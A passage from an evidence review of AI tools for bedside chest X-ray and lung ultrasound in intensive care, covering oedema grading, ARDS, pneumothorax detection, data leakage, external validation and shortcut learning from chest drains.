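| Radiologist | A: none | A: interstitial | A: alveolar | B: none | B: interstitial | B: alveolar |
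|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (50 films) | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Interstitial (30 films) | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Alveolar (20 films) | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Both programs grade 70 films correctly. Program A is never off by more than one grade, while program B is off by two grades on 10 films.

The disagreement expected by chance depends on how often the radiologist and each program used each grade. The radiologist graded 50 of the 100 films "none" and each program graded 20 "alveolar", so chance alone would produce 50 × 20/100 = 10 films with that combination. Across all pairs of different grades, chance would put 42 films one grade apart and 20 films two grades apart. Linear weights count a two-grade difference twice, so the expected disagreement is 42 + 2 × 20 = 82.

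Program A is one grade off on 30 films, so its linearly weighted kappa is 1 − 30/82, or 0.63. Program B is one grade off on 20 films and two grades off on 10, so its kappa is 1 − 40/82, or 0.51. With quadratic weights, A's kappa rises to 0.75 and B's stays at 0.51. Without weights, both are 0.52.

Kappa values from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same weights. Kappa also penalises a grade that is too high as much as one that is too low, although the two errors can lead to opposite treatments.

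### The Aachen films

Few X-rays have been graded, and the wording of routine reports is a poor substitute for grades. *Improving retrospective ARDS case-finding using a simple 72-h physiologic persistence rule* tested keyword searches of X-ray reports against expert review of the patients' records. The narrowest set of keywords found 43% of the patients with ARDS, with a specificity of 78%. The broadest set found 77%, but with a specificity of 29%, so it did little better than flagging patients at random.

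Radiologists in Aachen fill in a structured form for every bedside film. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Interpretation of Bedside Chest Radiographs*, Khader, Han and colleagues used the 2009 to 2020 forms to build a network that grades heart size, congestion, effusions, opacities and atelectasis. They tested it on 100 films against the majority vote of six radiologists. The network's weighted kappa was 0.86. The individual radiologists scored 0.81 to 0.84, even though their own votes counted towards the majority. Two intensive-care doctors scored 0.79 without the network's readings and 0.87 with them.

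These figures are impressive, but they cover all the findings together, and congestion is one of the harder ones, as the Aachen group's later dataset, TAIX-Ray, shows. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* (Truhn, Geiger and colleagues, 2026) describes 215,381 films from 47,724 intensive-care patients, taken between 2010 and 2023. One of 134 radiologists graded each film during routine work. The researchers split the films by patient, so that no patient appeared in both the training and the test set, and published a network as a baseline.

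The baseline detected congestion of any grade, including "questionable", with an AUC of 0.80 on the 42,928 test films. This was the lowest AUC among the eight findings; the AUC for right-sided effusion was 0.91. The network graded congestion with an accuracy of 55% and a linear weighted kappa of 0.40.

Radiologists graded congestion as absent on 33.9% of all the films, questionable on 11.2%, mild on 45.4%, moderate on 9.1% and severe on 0.3%. A program that answered "mild" every time would be right on about 45%, compared with the 55% above. A program that never recognised a severe case would lose only about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, although those patients are in the most danger.

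The fall in kappa from 0.86 to 0.40 does not mean that the newer network is worse. A majority vote of six readers evens out individual quirks, while a single reader's grade includes them, and no network can predict them all from the image. The Aachen radiologists could also see earlier scans and laboratory results. A radiologist who knows that a patient has heart failure may grade a doubtful film as congested, but the network lacks that information. The form also adds some confusion. Its "questionable" grade expresses doubt while the other grades express severity, yet the scale treats the step from "none" to "questionable" as equal to the step from "moderate" to "severe".

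Both networks were tested only on films from their own hospital. The licence for the *TAIX-Ray* dataset also forbids commercial use without permission.

### Blood tests and lung water as reference standards

Software trained on radiologists' grades tends to miss oedema that radiologists cannot see on the film. Olesen, Miger and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic imaging modalities in Dyspnoea and suspected acute heart failure*, pooled 30 studies of chest X-rays in breathless patients. X-rays detected congestion or acute heart failure with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 91%, measured against the studies' various reference standards. Readers missed the condition in about a third of the patients who had it.

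Some developers have instead used a blood test for BNP or NT-proBNP, natriuretic peptides that the heart releases when pressure stretches its walls. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of 103,489 X-rays in which a network predicted a raised BNP with an AUC of 0.82. The test gives an objective number, and many hospitals have thousands of results on file. But it measures strain on the heart, not fluid in the lungs. Kidney failure and sepsis, both common in intensive care, can also raise the result, while a patient with ARDS may have fluid-filled lungs and a fairly normal result.

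Thermodilution comes closest to measuring the fluid itself. Staff inject cold salt water into a central vein, and a sensor in the femoral artery records the change in blood temperature. Water in the lungs absorbs some of the cold and releases it slowly, so a wetter lung stretches out the temperature curve. The result is the extravascular lung water index, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight. *Extravascular lung water in critical care* (Jozwiak, Teboul and Monnet, 2015) reports that thermodilution is the only technique that measures lung water easily at the bedside, and that it agrees reasonably well with weighing the lungs. It does not show why the water is there, and it requires a catheter in an artery, which risks bleeding and clots, so only a few very sick patients have it.

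X-rays match thermodilution measurements of lung water poorly. Brown, Calfee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of thermodilution measured extravascular lung water with chest radiographic assessment*, compared X-rays with 476 daily measurements in 59 patients with ARDS or its milder form. Two clinicians together scored how much of each quarter of the lungs was white. The correlation between score and lung water was 0.35, rising to 0.48 after the researchers removed poor-quality films and those with possible atelectasis. A high score had a sensitivity of 93% for a high water index but a specificity of only 51%.

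Part of the problem was that at least half the patients started with the highest possible score, so the scale could not rank those patients or show them getting worse. Brown and colleagues add that X-rays are insensitive to small changes in lung water, and that their appearance depends on how far the lungs are inflated. *Extravascular lung water index measurement in critically ill children* found no correlation between lung water and the X-ray score.

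Schulz and colleagues reported surprisingly good results. They trained a network in Munich on 374 intensive-care films, each taken within 24 hours of a thermodilution measurement. On 97 later films, it separated patients above and below 15 ml/kg with an AUC of 0.98 and an accuracy of 93%. With five classes instead of two, accuracy was still 90%.

A network may detect traces of fluid that clinicians overlook. But lung water can change a good deal in 24 hours, and that change, along with ordinary measurement error, should put some patients near a class boundary in the wrong class. More boundaries should cause clearly more errors, so the small drop in accuracy is hard to explain. The network's films came from only two X-ray machines in one hospital, and Schulz and colleagues call for outside confirmation.

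### Heart failure or ARDS

The definition of ARDS requires shadows in both lungs that heart failure or fluid overload does not explain, but an X-ray alone often cannot show whether either one is the cause. Much of the newer evidence does not address this distinction.

*Diagnostic Performance of the Radiographic Assessment of Lung Edema Score* (Zimatore, Jabaudon and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.93 for identifying ARDS with the RALE score. Readers score each quarter of the lungs from 0 to 4 for the extent of white shadowing and from 1 to 3 for its density, multiply the two, and add up the quarters for a maximum of 48. In 236 ventilated patients, a cutoff of 20 identified ARDS with 85% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and the readers agreed closely. But the researchers excluded patients with cardiogenic oedema, whose films could well score above 20. The evaluation is also partly circular,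 because doctors need shadows on the film to diagnose ARDS.

Caldonazzo and colleagues avoided the circularity by using CT as the reference standard, though they too excluded cardiogenic oedema. The two intensivists detected 80% and 78% of ARDS cases on the films, with specificities of 54% and 76% and kappas against CT of 0.29 and 0.44. When there were no shadows in the upper lungs, sensitivity fell to 67% and 54%. Because 81% of these patients had ARDS, more than half of those whose films looked free of it had it on CT. A network that exactly copied such readings would miss about a fifth of the cases.

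*Deep learning to detect acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest radiographs*, by Sjoding and colleagues (2021), tested a network on patients with dangerously low oxygen from any acute cause, presumably including some with heart failure. On 413 films, each reviewed by at least six physicians, the network's sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 88%. The reference standard was the physicians' reading of the films, so the result does not show that they or the network could identify the cause of the oedema.

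Adding a second kind of information is a more promising approach. In *AI model can differentiate pneumonia and pulmonary edema*, Morton (2023) reports that a San Diego group combined a pneumonia detector with a network that estimates NT-proBNP from the X-ray. In intensive care, though, a blood test can measure NT-proBNP, and an ultrasound can show directly how well the heart pumps. Some patients have both ARDS and heart failure, so neither label alone is enough.

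### Tests at other hospitals, and what products report

Few of these networks have been tested on films from elsewhere. An exception is the network in *Uncertainty-Aware Convolutional Neural Network for Identifying Bilateral Opacities on Chest X-rays*, which was trained to label unclear films "equivocal" instead of forcing an answer. Its AUC held up on an external set (0.84, against 0.82 on the developers' own test films), but its sensitivity there was 73%, so it missed about one in four films with shadows in both lungs. It detects only these shadows, which pneumonia can cause as easily as oedema. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* describes a similar precaution for a version of Sjoding's network, in which a middle band of scores counts as uncertain.

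Two more recent validations used data other than bedside X-ray images. *Development and external validation of a detection model to retrospectively identify patients* (2025) describes software that detects ARDS from vital signs, laboratory results, medication and the text of X-ray reports. *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* describes a prospective test on 234 breathless emergency patients, in which sensitivity and specificity were both 89% against radiologists' reports.

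A hospital also cannot assume that a commercial chest X-ray product reports oedema. The Fujifilm software tested in Tokyo has no separate mark for it. The findings model in *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a trial protocol, covers consolidation, lung opacity, atelectasis, enlarged heart, pneumothorax and pleural effusion, but not oedema. Such a tool might mark a film showing heart failure as "lung opacity", "enlarged heart" and "effusion", and leave the doctor to diagnose oedema from these findings. A regulator's clearance applies only to the uses and findings it names, so clearance for pneumothorax or effusion does not cover detecting oedema, let alone grading it.

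### What a wrong grade can do to treatment

Doctors use oedema readings to decide whether a patient needs more fluid or less. If software grades pneumonia or atelectasis as oedema, a doctor may prescribe diuretics for a patient who is already short of fluid. The diuretics then lower blood volume and blood pressure, so the kidneys and other organs receive less blood. This is especially dangerous in sepsis, where widened and leaking vessels have already left the circulation underfilled.

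Conversely, if the grade is too low, a doctor treating low blood pressure may give another litre of fluid to a patient whose lungs are already filling. As Jozwiak and colleagues explain, extra lung water impairs gas exchange and stiffens the lungs, so the ventilator has to apply more pressure. If the patient has unrecognised ARDS, staff may also continue with breaths that are too large for the injured lungs. Caldonazzo and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors fail to recognise about 40% of ARDS cases.

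Even a correct grade can mislead, because a patient with septic shock and ARDS can have too much water in the lungs but too little circulating blood. A doctor therefore also needs the blood pressure, the urine output, an ultrasound of the heart and the record of fluid given and lost. Schulz and colleagues speculate that doctors might one day set diuretic doses using software's estimate of lung water from an X-ray. Nobody in their study received treatment on that basis, so it provides no evidence that this would be safe.

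Comparing one day's grade with the next adds a further risk. The Aachen baseline is 55% accurate, so if its errors on different days were independent, it would grade both of two successive films of an unchanged patient correctly only about 30% of the time. Errors on the same patient are probably similar, which would make the grades steadier. Even so, a change from "mild" to "moderate" may come from the patient's position or the depth of a breath, and a doctor who mistakes it for new fluid may start an unnecessary diuretic.

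## Automated lung ultrasound for both conditions

Unlike an X-ray, an ultrasound clip records movement, and software that detects pneumothorax on ultrasound relies mainly on whether the surface of the lung moves. Software for oedema counts B-lines, which increase in number as the lung takes up fluid. Both results depend heavily on where and how the operator holds the probe.

### The signs in a moving image and in M-mode

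B-mode, the ordinary moving image, shows a slice through the chest wall with the surface of the lung as a bright line beneath it. M-mode plots one scan line through that slice over time, so still tissue appears as straight horizontal lines and moving tissue as a grainy texture. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* (Orosz, Szabó and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to tell apart the four patterns in the table.

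| Pattern | Moving image | M-mode | Meaning at that spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sliding | The lung surface glides with each breath | Straight lines above the lung surface, grain below ("seashore sign") | No pneumothorax |
| Lung pulse | The surface does not glide but twitches with the heartbeat | Straight lines broken by a thin vertical line at each beat | No pneumothorax, but little or no air is moving in that lung |
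| No movement | The surface is still | Straight lines from top to bottom ("barcode sign") | Probably a pneumothorax |
| Lung point | Sliding lung meets still lung | Seashore and barcode side by side | Pneumothorax |

Orosz and colleagues' program builds its own M-mode image by taking the same column of pixels from every frame of a video and setting the columns side by side. This lets an ordinary image-recognition network assess movement from a still image. Five networks each estimate the probability of each of the four patterns, and the program averages their estimates.

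Most other programs classify clips only as sliding or no sliding, so they have no category for the lung point, the strongest ultrasound evidence of a pneumothorax. Ishikawa (2026) tested one such model in *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs*. The model's average probability of "no sliding" was 0.50 for clips without movement, 0.31 for clips with a lung point and 0.19 for clips with normal sliding, so it scored the lung point closer to normal than to abnormal.

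The model's score for the lung pulse was even lower, at 0.14, though Ishikawa had only 11 such clips. Ishikawa counts this as a failure because the lung is not sliding, although it is the right answer for detecting a pneumothorax. But a lung pulse can also mean that the breathing tube has gone in too far and one lung is getting no air, which a display reading "sliding present" would hide.

B-lines appear when fluid or other dense material just below the lung surface makes the sound bounce back and forth. Because they start at the lung itself, they rule out a pneumothorax at that spot. A typical counting tool reports the highest number of B-lines found in any single frame, so one misread frame can inflate the result for a whole clip.

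### How frames from one patient inflate accuracy

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Lung Ultrasound for Pneumothorax* (Dal and Akyol, 2025) compared software with CT in 46 patients in Kastamonu, Turkey, half of whom had a pneumothorax. A thoracic surgeon recorded a ten-second video of each patient, and the researchers extracted 60 frames from each video, 2,760 in all. They kept only every fifth frame, 552 in total, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

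They first divided these frames at random into training, validation and test sets. The best network classified 99.1% of the test frames correctly. But each patient had contributed 12 frames, so almost every patient in the test set also had frames in the training set. All 12 share the same ribs, the same layer of fat and the same diagnosis. A network can therefore score well by recognising the patient, without learning what a pneumothorax looks like. This is called data leakage, because the training data contain information about the test answers.

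Splitting the data by patient solves this problem. Dal and Akyol put 26 patients in the training set, 10 in the validation set and 10 in the test set. The accuracy of the network that had scored 99.1% fell to 87.5%. A different network did best, with an accuracy of 90%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100%. The 99.1% may be wrong, because it implies one error in 111 frames and the text of the paper reports four. Four errors would give 96.4%, which is still well above the accuracy on new patients.

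The 80% sensitivity is very uncertain. The network missed 12 of 60 frames with a pneumothorax, and those 60 frames came from only five patients. If every frame were an independent case, the 95% confidence interval would be about 68 to 89%. But missing every frame from a single patient would account for all 12 errors. When the researchers classified whole videos, one per patient, the software found four of the five pneumothoraces. The 95% confidence interval for that result is 28 to 99.5%, so the software could be nearly useless or excellent. The 100% specificity also rests on five patients, and the true value could be as low as 48%.

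Earlier animal research had the same problem. Dal and Akyol describe one group that reported sensitivities and specificities of 97 to 99% on scans of pigs, possibly with frames from the same animal in both the training and test sets. Another group tested its software on each of four pigs after training it on the other three, and got a sensitivity of 78 to 84% and a specificity of 82 to 87%.

Splitting the data by patient prevents leakage but does not make the patients representative. In the Kastamonu study, one surgeon scanned everyone with one device at one place on the side of the chest. All the pneumothoraces were traumatic or spontaneous, so none came from a ventilator or a needle procedure.

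### A perfect score, mostly on cadavers

Orosz and colleagues put no subject in both the training and test sets, and still reported a sensitivity and specificity of 100% on 48 clips. They intend the software for intensive care and collected many of their scans in a university hospital's intensive care unit. However, only two living patients had a pneumothorax. The other 23 cases were ventilated cadavers, into whose chests the researchers had put 200, 400 and then 600 millilitres of air. The clips without a pneumothorax all came from living people, 79 patients and 10 healthy doctors who held their breath to produce a lung pulse.

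The researchers kept the two living patients with pneumothorax for the test, where they provided 12 of the 24 positive clips. Every training clip with pneumothorax therefore came from a dead body, and every clip without it came from a living person. The software could have partly learned to distinguish the dead from the living, for instance by the small movements that a heartbeat causes. It recognised pneumothorax in all 12 clips from the living patients, which is evidence against this, but two patients are very few. The published confidence interval, which starts at 85.8%, is too narrow because it treats each clip as a separate case.

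Eleven doctors, each with more than ten years' experience of lung ultrasound, judged the same clips. Their average sensitivity and specificity were 95.8% and 81.0% on the moving images, and 92.8% and 73.5% on M-mode. The five clips that misled them most were all of volunteers holding their breath. The researchers had included these clips because they are difficult, and had trained the software on similar ones, so the gap between doctors and software would probably be smaller on an ordinary ward.

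The doctors also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.70 for moving images and 0.58 for M-mode. Many ultrasound studies use expert readings of the clips as the reference standard, so another expert would probably have agreed with the software on some of the clips counted as errors.

### Scans from other hospitals

Software that handles new patients well may still do worse on scans from another hospital. Ishikawa trained a model on 48 clips from one collection of thoracic surgery patients. Its AUC was 0.96 on held-out clips from that collection and 0.71 on 213 clips from public online videos. Restricting the online clips to those recorded with the same shape of probe raised their AUC only to 0.72. Some of the drop may come from wrong labels, because Ishikawa labelled the online clips from their titles, captions and narration without asking doctors to check the labels.

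Wu, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Generalizability and Performance of an Ultrasound Deep Learning Model*, ran a more realistic test of software developed in London, Ontario, using 641 clips from 238 patients in Edmonton, Ottawa and Santiago. Sensitivity for absent lung sliding was still 92%, but specificity was 74%, compared with 87% in London. After they retrained the software on a third of the new clips, split by patient, specificity rose to 82% on the rest and sensitivity did not fall. A hospital that buys such a tool may therefore have to supply some of its own scans to reduce false alarms to a tolerable level.

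### When a beginner holds the probe

Software can help a beginner obtain a usable lung ultrasound image or interpret it. Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*, tested software for obtaining images. Nurses, respiratory therapists and medical assistants scanned 176 breathless patients at four sites, while the software guided the probe and saved a clip when the image was good enough. A panel of experts judged 98.3% of the examinations to be of diagnostic quality, about the same as for experts scanning without the software. This result does not measure diagnostic accuracy. Imaging Technology News' *GE HealthCare Expands Vscan Air AI Capabilities with Lung Guidance and AutoAS* (2026) reports that GE HealthCare announced a similar function for a handheld scanner in November 2026.

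Interpretation is also hard for doctors who already use ultrasound. In *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, beginners interpreted 68.7% of clips correctly without help, advanced users 73.4% and experts 95.0%. In *AI-Assisted Lung Sliding Detection in Point-of-Care Ultrasound by Marine Corps Corpsmen* (Côté, Prager and colleagues, 2026), five US military medics judged 50 clips with and without software. With it, their sensitivity for absent lung sliding rose from 63 to 90% and their specificity from 70 to 86%. The medics did no scanning, and their two readings of the same clips were as little as two hours apart.

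*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Pneumothorax Detection Via Novice-Acquired Ultrasound* (Cote, Smith and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to everyday use in intensive care. After five minutes of instruction, medical students and bedside nurses in Ontario scanned patients who had just had a chest drain removed. About four in five of the patients were in intensive care. The software analysed the clips afterwards, and experts' readings of the same clips were the reference standard.

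| | Experts: sliding absent | Experts: sliding present |
|---|---|---|
| Software: absent | 76 | 113 |
| Software: present | 22 | 557 |

Sensitivity was 78% and specificity 83%. In an earlier test on 818 clips from various sites, the same software had reached 94% and 88%. Cote and colleagues attribute the drop partly to poorer images and partly to the use of the scanner's abdominal setting, since most of the training clips were recorded with the lung setting. They had already recalibrated the software on the first 12 patients. They also excluded 80 unreadable clips, which on a ward would have required a repeat scan.

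The results look much better against X-ray reports. On the first scan, the software flagged every patient whose X-ray showed a pneumothorax, and on the second it flagged all but one. But there were only 13 such patients, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 75%. And if the X-ray missed a pneumothorax, it did not count as an error when the software missed it too.

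The scoring rule also helped, because one positive clip was enough to flag a patient. If each clip has a 17% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the software would falsely flag about 60% of patients who have normal sliding and five clips. Frequent flags may also explain why the software outscored the experts, who found 92% of the same pneumothoraces on the first scan and 69% on the second. The founder and several employees of Deep Breathe, which makes the software, co-wrote the paper.

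### Automatic B-line counts

Two 2025 studies of automatic B-line counting reached very different conclusions. Labaf, Åhman-Persson and colleagues, in *Performance of a point-of-care ultrasound platform for artificial intelligence-enabled assessment*, tested the counter in a GE scanner on 55 hospital patients in Sweden, about a third of whom had heart failure. One doctor scanned 12 zones of each chest, and two experts counted the lines without seeing the software's results.

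The software counted a median of 23.5 B-lines per patient, while the experts counted 2.8. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of counts match perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.92 between the experts but 0.28 between the experts and the software. With three or more B-lines as the threshold for an abnormal zone, 9% of zones were abnormal by the experts' counts and 49% by the software's. A doctor who trusted the software could have given diuretics to patients without pulmonary oedema.

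In 14% of the zones, the software had analysed the gap between the wrong pair of ribs. In a few others, it had counted rib shadows or the ragged edge of consolidated lung as B-lines. Much of the overcounting remained unexplained. Labaf and colleagues note that the manufacturer's marketing cites a four-patient study with better agreement (0.79). Other B-line counters may do better. The review *Advances in bedside imaging* cites one whose agreement with five experts was 0.84.

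Ienghong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *The diagnostic performance of automatic B-lines detection for evaluating pulmonary edema*, studied emergency residents in Khon Kaen, Thailand, who scanned breathless patients with a Mindray scanner after one month of ultrasound training. Automatic B-line counting had a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 77.2% for pulmonary oedema, compared with 82.7% and 63.1% when the residents counted by eye.

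The design cannot show that the counter caused the improvement. Ienghong and colleagues worked from old records, and each resident had chosen whether to use the counter, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The reference standard was the final diagnosis recorded by the treating doctors, who could have seen the ultrasound result. The published confidence interval for sensitivity, 92.8 to 98.5%, is far too narrow, since only 35 of the 66 patients had oedema and even 34 correct out of 35 would give an interval of 85 to 99.9%. The researchers also excluded patients with interstitial lung disease, who often have B-lines without oedema.

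The Swedish study compared counts and the Thai study compared diagnoses, so both sets of results could be right. A counter that reports too many lines will catch most cases of oedema but also raise false alarms. Neither study enrolled an intensive-care population, and Labaf and colleagues required patients to be able to sit up and give consent.

### How ultrasound misleads the software

If the operator moves the probe during a recording, the whole image shifts, and the software may wrongly classify this as lung sliding. Wu and colleagues found two such clips among the pneumothorax-like scans that their software had missed. The opposite error occurs when the software builds its M-mode image from the wrong depth. Fat and muscle above the lung do not slide with breathing, so they produce the same barcode pattern as a pneumothorax. *Detection of pneumothorax on ultrasound using artificial intelligence*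 describes a program that detected 18 of 21 pneumothoraces but correctly classified only 18 of 24 clips without one, partly because of chest-wall movement and solid lung.

Some places on the chest give no usable view of the lung. In the Swedish study, the lung surface was not visible in 26 clips, and 22 of these came from one zone at the left front of the chest, where the heart blocked the view.

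Air under the skin is a worse obstacle, because it stops the sound from reaching the lung. The same leak that causes a pneumothorax can push air into the chest wall, so the scan may fail in the patients who most need it. Orosz and colleagues cite reports that M-mode can sometimes help. Software that always gives an answer is dangerous here, because a bright, motionless layer of trapped air can look like a lung that has stopped sliding.

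Even when the software correctly reports absent sliding, the cause may not be a pneumothorax. The breathing tube may have gone in too far, in which case the treatment is to pull it back, and a drain would only add an injury. Adhesions (scar tissue that sticks the lung to the chest wall) also stop the sliding, and a drain inserted there could enter the lung. A lung pulse or B-lines would show that the lung still touches the chest wall, but a program that reports only on sliding does not report these signs.

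B-lines show that something has replaced air near the lung surface, but not what replaced it or why. In cardiogenic oedema they tend to be widespread and to start from a smooth lung surface. In ARDS and other inflammatory lung disease the surface is often irregular and broken, and the B-lines may be patchy. Labaf and colleagues suspect that their software failed to distinguish these two kinds of B-line. Counting B-lines alone ignores the shape of the lung surface, which provides much of the evidence on whether a patient needs diuretics or treatment for ARDS.

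### After a doubtful X-ray

Ultrasound is most useful for answering a specific question about an X-ray. If a line on the film could be either a skin fold or the edge of a collapsed lung, the operator can put the probe over that part of the chest and look for lung sliding or a lung point. If the lower chest looks white on the film, ultrasound can show whether fluid lies around the lung or within it, and the operator can look at the heart in the same session.

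A beginner's scan read by software is less conclusive. Suppose the chance of a pneumothorax after the chest film is 20%, and the software has the sensitivity and specificity reported from Ontario. A reading of "sliding present" lowers the chance to about 6%, while "sliding absent" raises it only to 53%. A patient with absent sliding therefore needs an expert scan or CT before anyone inserts a drain, unless the patient is collapsing. These percentages are rough because the Ontario figures measure detection of absent sliding in single clips, not of pneumothorax in patients.

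One clip is rarely enough. Cote and colleagues found that absent lung sliding was usually confined to a single zone, most often at the upper outer chest. Their patients were sitting up, but when a patient lies flat, the air is more likely to be at the front. Recording twelve zones for five seconds each takes a minute, but staff also need time to position the patient, move dressings and leads, and clean the probe.

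Cote and colleagues cite an estimate that their hospital could cut its yearly imaging costs from 1.4 million to 0.84 million Canadian dollars by replacing routine X-rays with ultrasound in these checks. Most of the cost is physician time rather than equipment. Nurses using software could reduce it further, but someone would still have to check the flagged clips. In the Ontario study, a doctor who reviewed only those clips would have looked at 189 instead of 768. Of those 189, 113 were false alarms. The doctor would not have seen the 22 clips in which the software missed absent sliding.

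## When the software reads something other than the disease

A neural network trained on labelled X-rays learns whatever features separate the two labels, whether or not they are signs of the disease. If most films labelled "pneumothorax" also show a chest drain, the network can score well by finding drains. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is especially dangerous here because doctors usually insert the drain after they have found the pneumothorax, so patients with drains are already being treated. A patient whose lung was punctured by a needle an hour ago needs the alert most but has no drain yet, so a network that relies on drains is likely to miss the pneumothorax.

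### How drains inflate the AUC

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A radiologist reviewed the errors of a public network trained on the NIH films and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were on films without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

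This could not be seen from the overall AUC of 0.87. If the films without pneumothorax stay the same, the overall AUC is the average of the subgroup AUCs, weighted by the number of cases in each, so a subgroup with a fifth of the cases has little effect on it. (By that rule the overall figure should be 0.91, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem of unlabelled subgroups "hidden stratification". It can also arise without a shortcut, when the cases in a subgroup are rare or subtle. For example, a network for hip fractures detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones.

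The drain effect was strong in a test on supine films from Munich. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested CheXNet, a research network from 2017, on 6,248 films (the methods section gives 6,258). A drain was visible on 73% of the films with a pneumothorax and on 13% of the others. The ranges in the table cover three sizes of pneumothorax.

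| Films with a pneumothorax | Films without one | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No drain | Drain | 0.48–0.59 |
| All | All | 0.72–0.82 |
| Drain | No drain | 0.80–0.88 |

In the first row, the network had to score untreated pneumothoraces higher than films that showed a drain but no pneumothorax. It did little better than chance, even with large pneumothoraces. The AUC was 0.59 for gaps between lung and chest wall of under 1 centimetre, 0.48 for gaps of 1 to 2 centimetres and 0.55 for gaps of more than 2 centimetres.

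The first row is a deliberately hard comparison, and the second is closer to everyday practice. But a program that flagged every image showing a drain, without analysing the lungs, would have found 73% of the Munich pneumothoraces with a specificity of 87%. Its AUC would have been 0.80, about the same as CheXNet's.

Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 upright emergency films, none of which showed drains or other foreign material. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.72, below the 0.89 its developers had reported. Radiology residents achieved 0.96 and residents in other specialties 0.84.

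CheXNet is not a commercial product, so these numbers do not apply to software on sale. But if a manufacturer publishes only an overall AUC, readers cannot tell whether its product has the same fault. A shortcut such as a drain differs from a lookalike because it tends to accompany a pneumothorax without resembling one. Skin folds are lookalikes, and they caused most of the false alarms that Nakamura and colleagues recorded in Tokyo.

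### Two attempts to remove the shortcut

One remedy is to outline the pneumothorax on the training films. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, did this in Munich with the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers. Their final network trained on 75,067 films, with an outline on every film that showed a pneumothorax. On 3,062 supine films, its AUC was 0.88 overall, 0.89 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.83 for those without. An earlier version, which had outlines for only 47% of its pneumothorax films, had AUCs of 0.77 with a drain and 0.60 without.

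The outlines may not account for all of the improvement. For the final version, the developers also dropped every pneumothorax label that came from text-mining and added films from several hospitals, including a few from the test hospital. The drain effect persisted most clearly for gaps of less than 1 centimetre, perhaps because many of these were too small to outline for training. Outlining may also suppress shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

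In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician asked a coding agent for a pneumothorax classifier that did not depend on drains. The agent was a program based on Claude Opus 4.6 that writes and runs its own code. The NIH films have no drain labels, so the agent first built a drain detector from a small public set with those labels. On held-out films, the detector found every drain and was right 97.1% of the time. The agent then used it to label the remaining films.

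The agent then changed the training in two main ways. It balanced the mix of films with and without pneumothorax and with and without drains, so that a drain no longer predicted pneumothorax. It also used adversarial training, in which one part of the network is trained to detect a drain from the internal features, while those features are adjusted to prevent this. The agent could try up to 30 changes and kept only those that improved the result on validation films. It never had access to the test films.

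The share of false alarms that were on films with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, compared with the 16% expected if drains had played no role. The share of misses that were on films without a drain fell from 84% to 32%. On drain-free films from Nagoya, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.90. It rose less, from 0.82 to 0.86, on SIIM-ACR, a public collection with outlined pneumothoraces. Rueckel and colleagues note that the SIIM-ACR films they used came from the NIH collection, so this may not be an independent test.

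These shares show where the errors fall, not how many there are. If a program raises 100 false alarms, 40 of them on films with drains, and a new version raises 200, 38 of them on such films, the share falls from 40% to 19% although the false alarms have doubled. At its default threshold, the final classifier found only about 60% of pneumothoraces, with a specificity of 84%. Sensitivity was 68% on films without a drain and 55% on films with one. The user guide that the agent wrote therefore warns that nobody has validated the classifier for patients who already have a drain. This limits its use in intensive care, where a drain can block or slip and let the lung collapse again.

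### Other cues and differences between patients

Drains are the best-documented cue for pneumothorax, but a network can use anything in the image that correlates with the label. The metal letters that mark left and right differ between hospitals, and some hospitals print "portable" on bedside films. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists such site-specific artefacts, along with traces of a patient's care, among the known causes of failure in medical imaging software.

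As an invented example, suppose a test set for oedema software contains 1,000 portable films, 300 of them with oedema, and 1,000 films of patients who could stand, 50 of them with oedema. A program that recognised only the word "portable" would flag 300 of the 350 cases, or 86%, with a specificity of 58%. Its AUC would be 0.72. In an intensive care unit, where nearly every film is portable, the AUC would fall to about 0.5.

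Sensitivity can also be lower in some groups of patients. *Beyond Metadata* names underdiagnosis as one cause. If doctors have missed a disease more often in certain groups, the training labels mark the missed cases as clear, and the network learns to repeat the error. Sensitivity may also be lower in groups with few films in the training set.

An apparent gap may instead reflect the mix of cases, for example if one group has smaller pneumothoraces. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, partly controlled for this by using the same number of films with and without each of seven findings for each sex and age group. They found no difference by sex or age in five models. Their test could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 percentage points or more, and it did not cover ethnicity or body size. Two of the models missed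 every pneumothorax, so their sensitivity was zero in every group and could not show a gap.

### General-purpose models on chest X-rays

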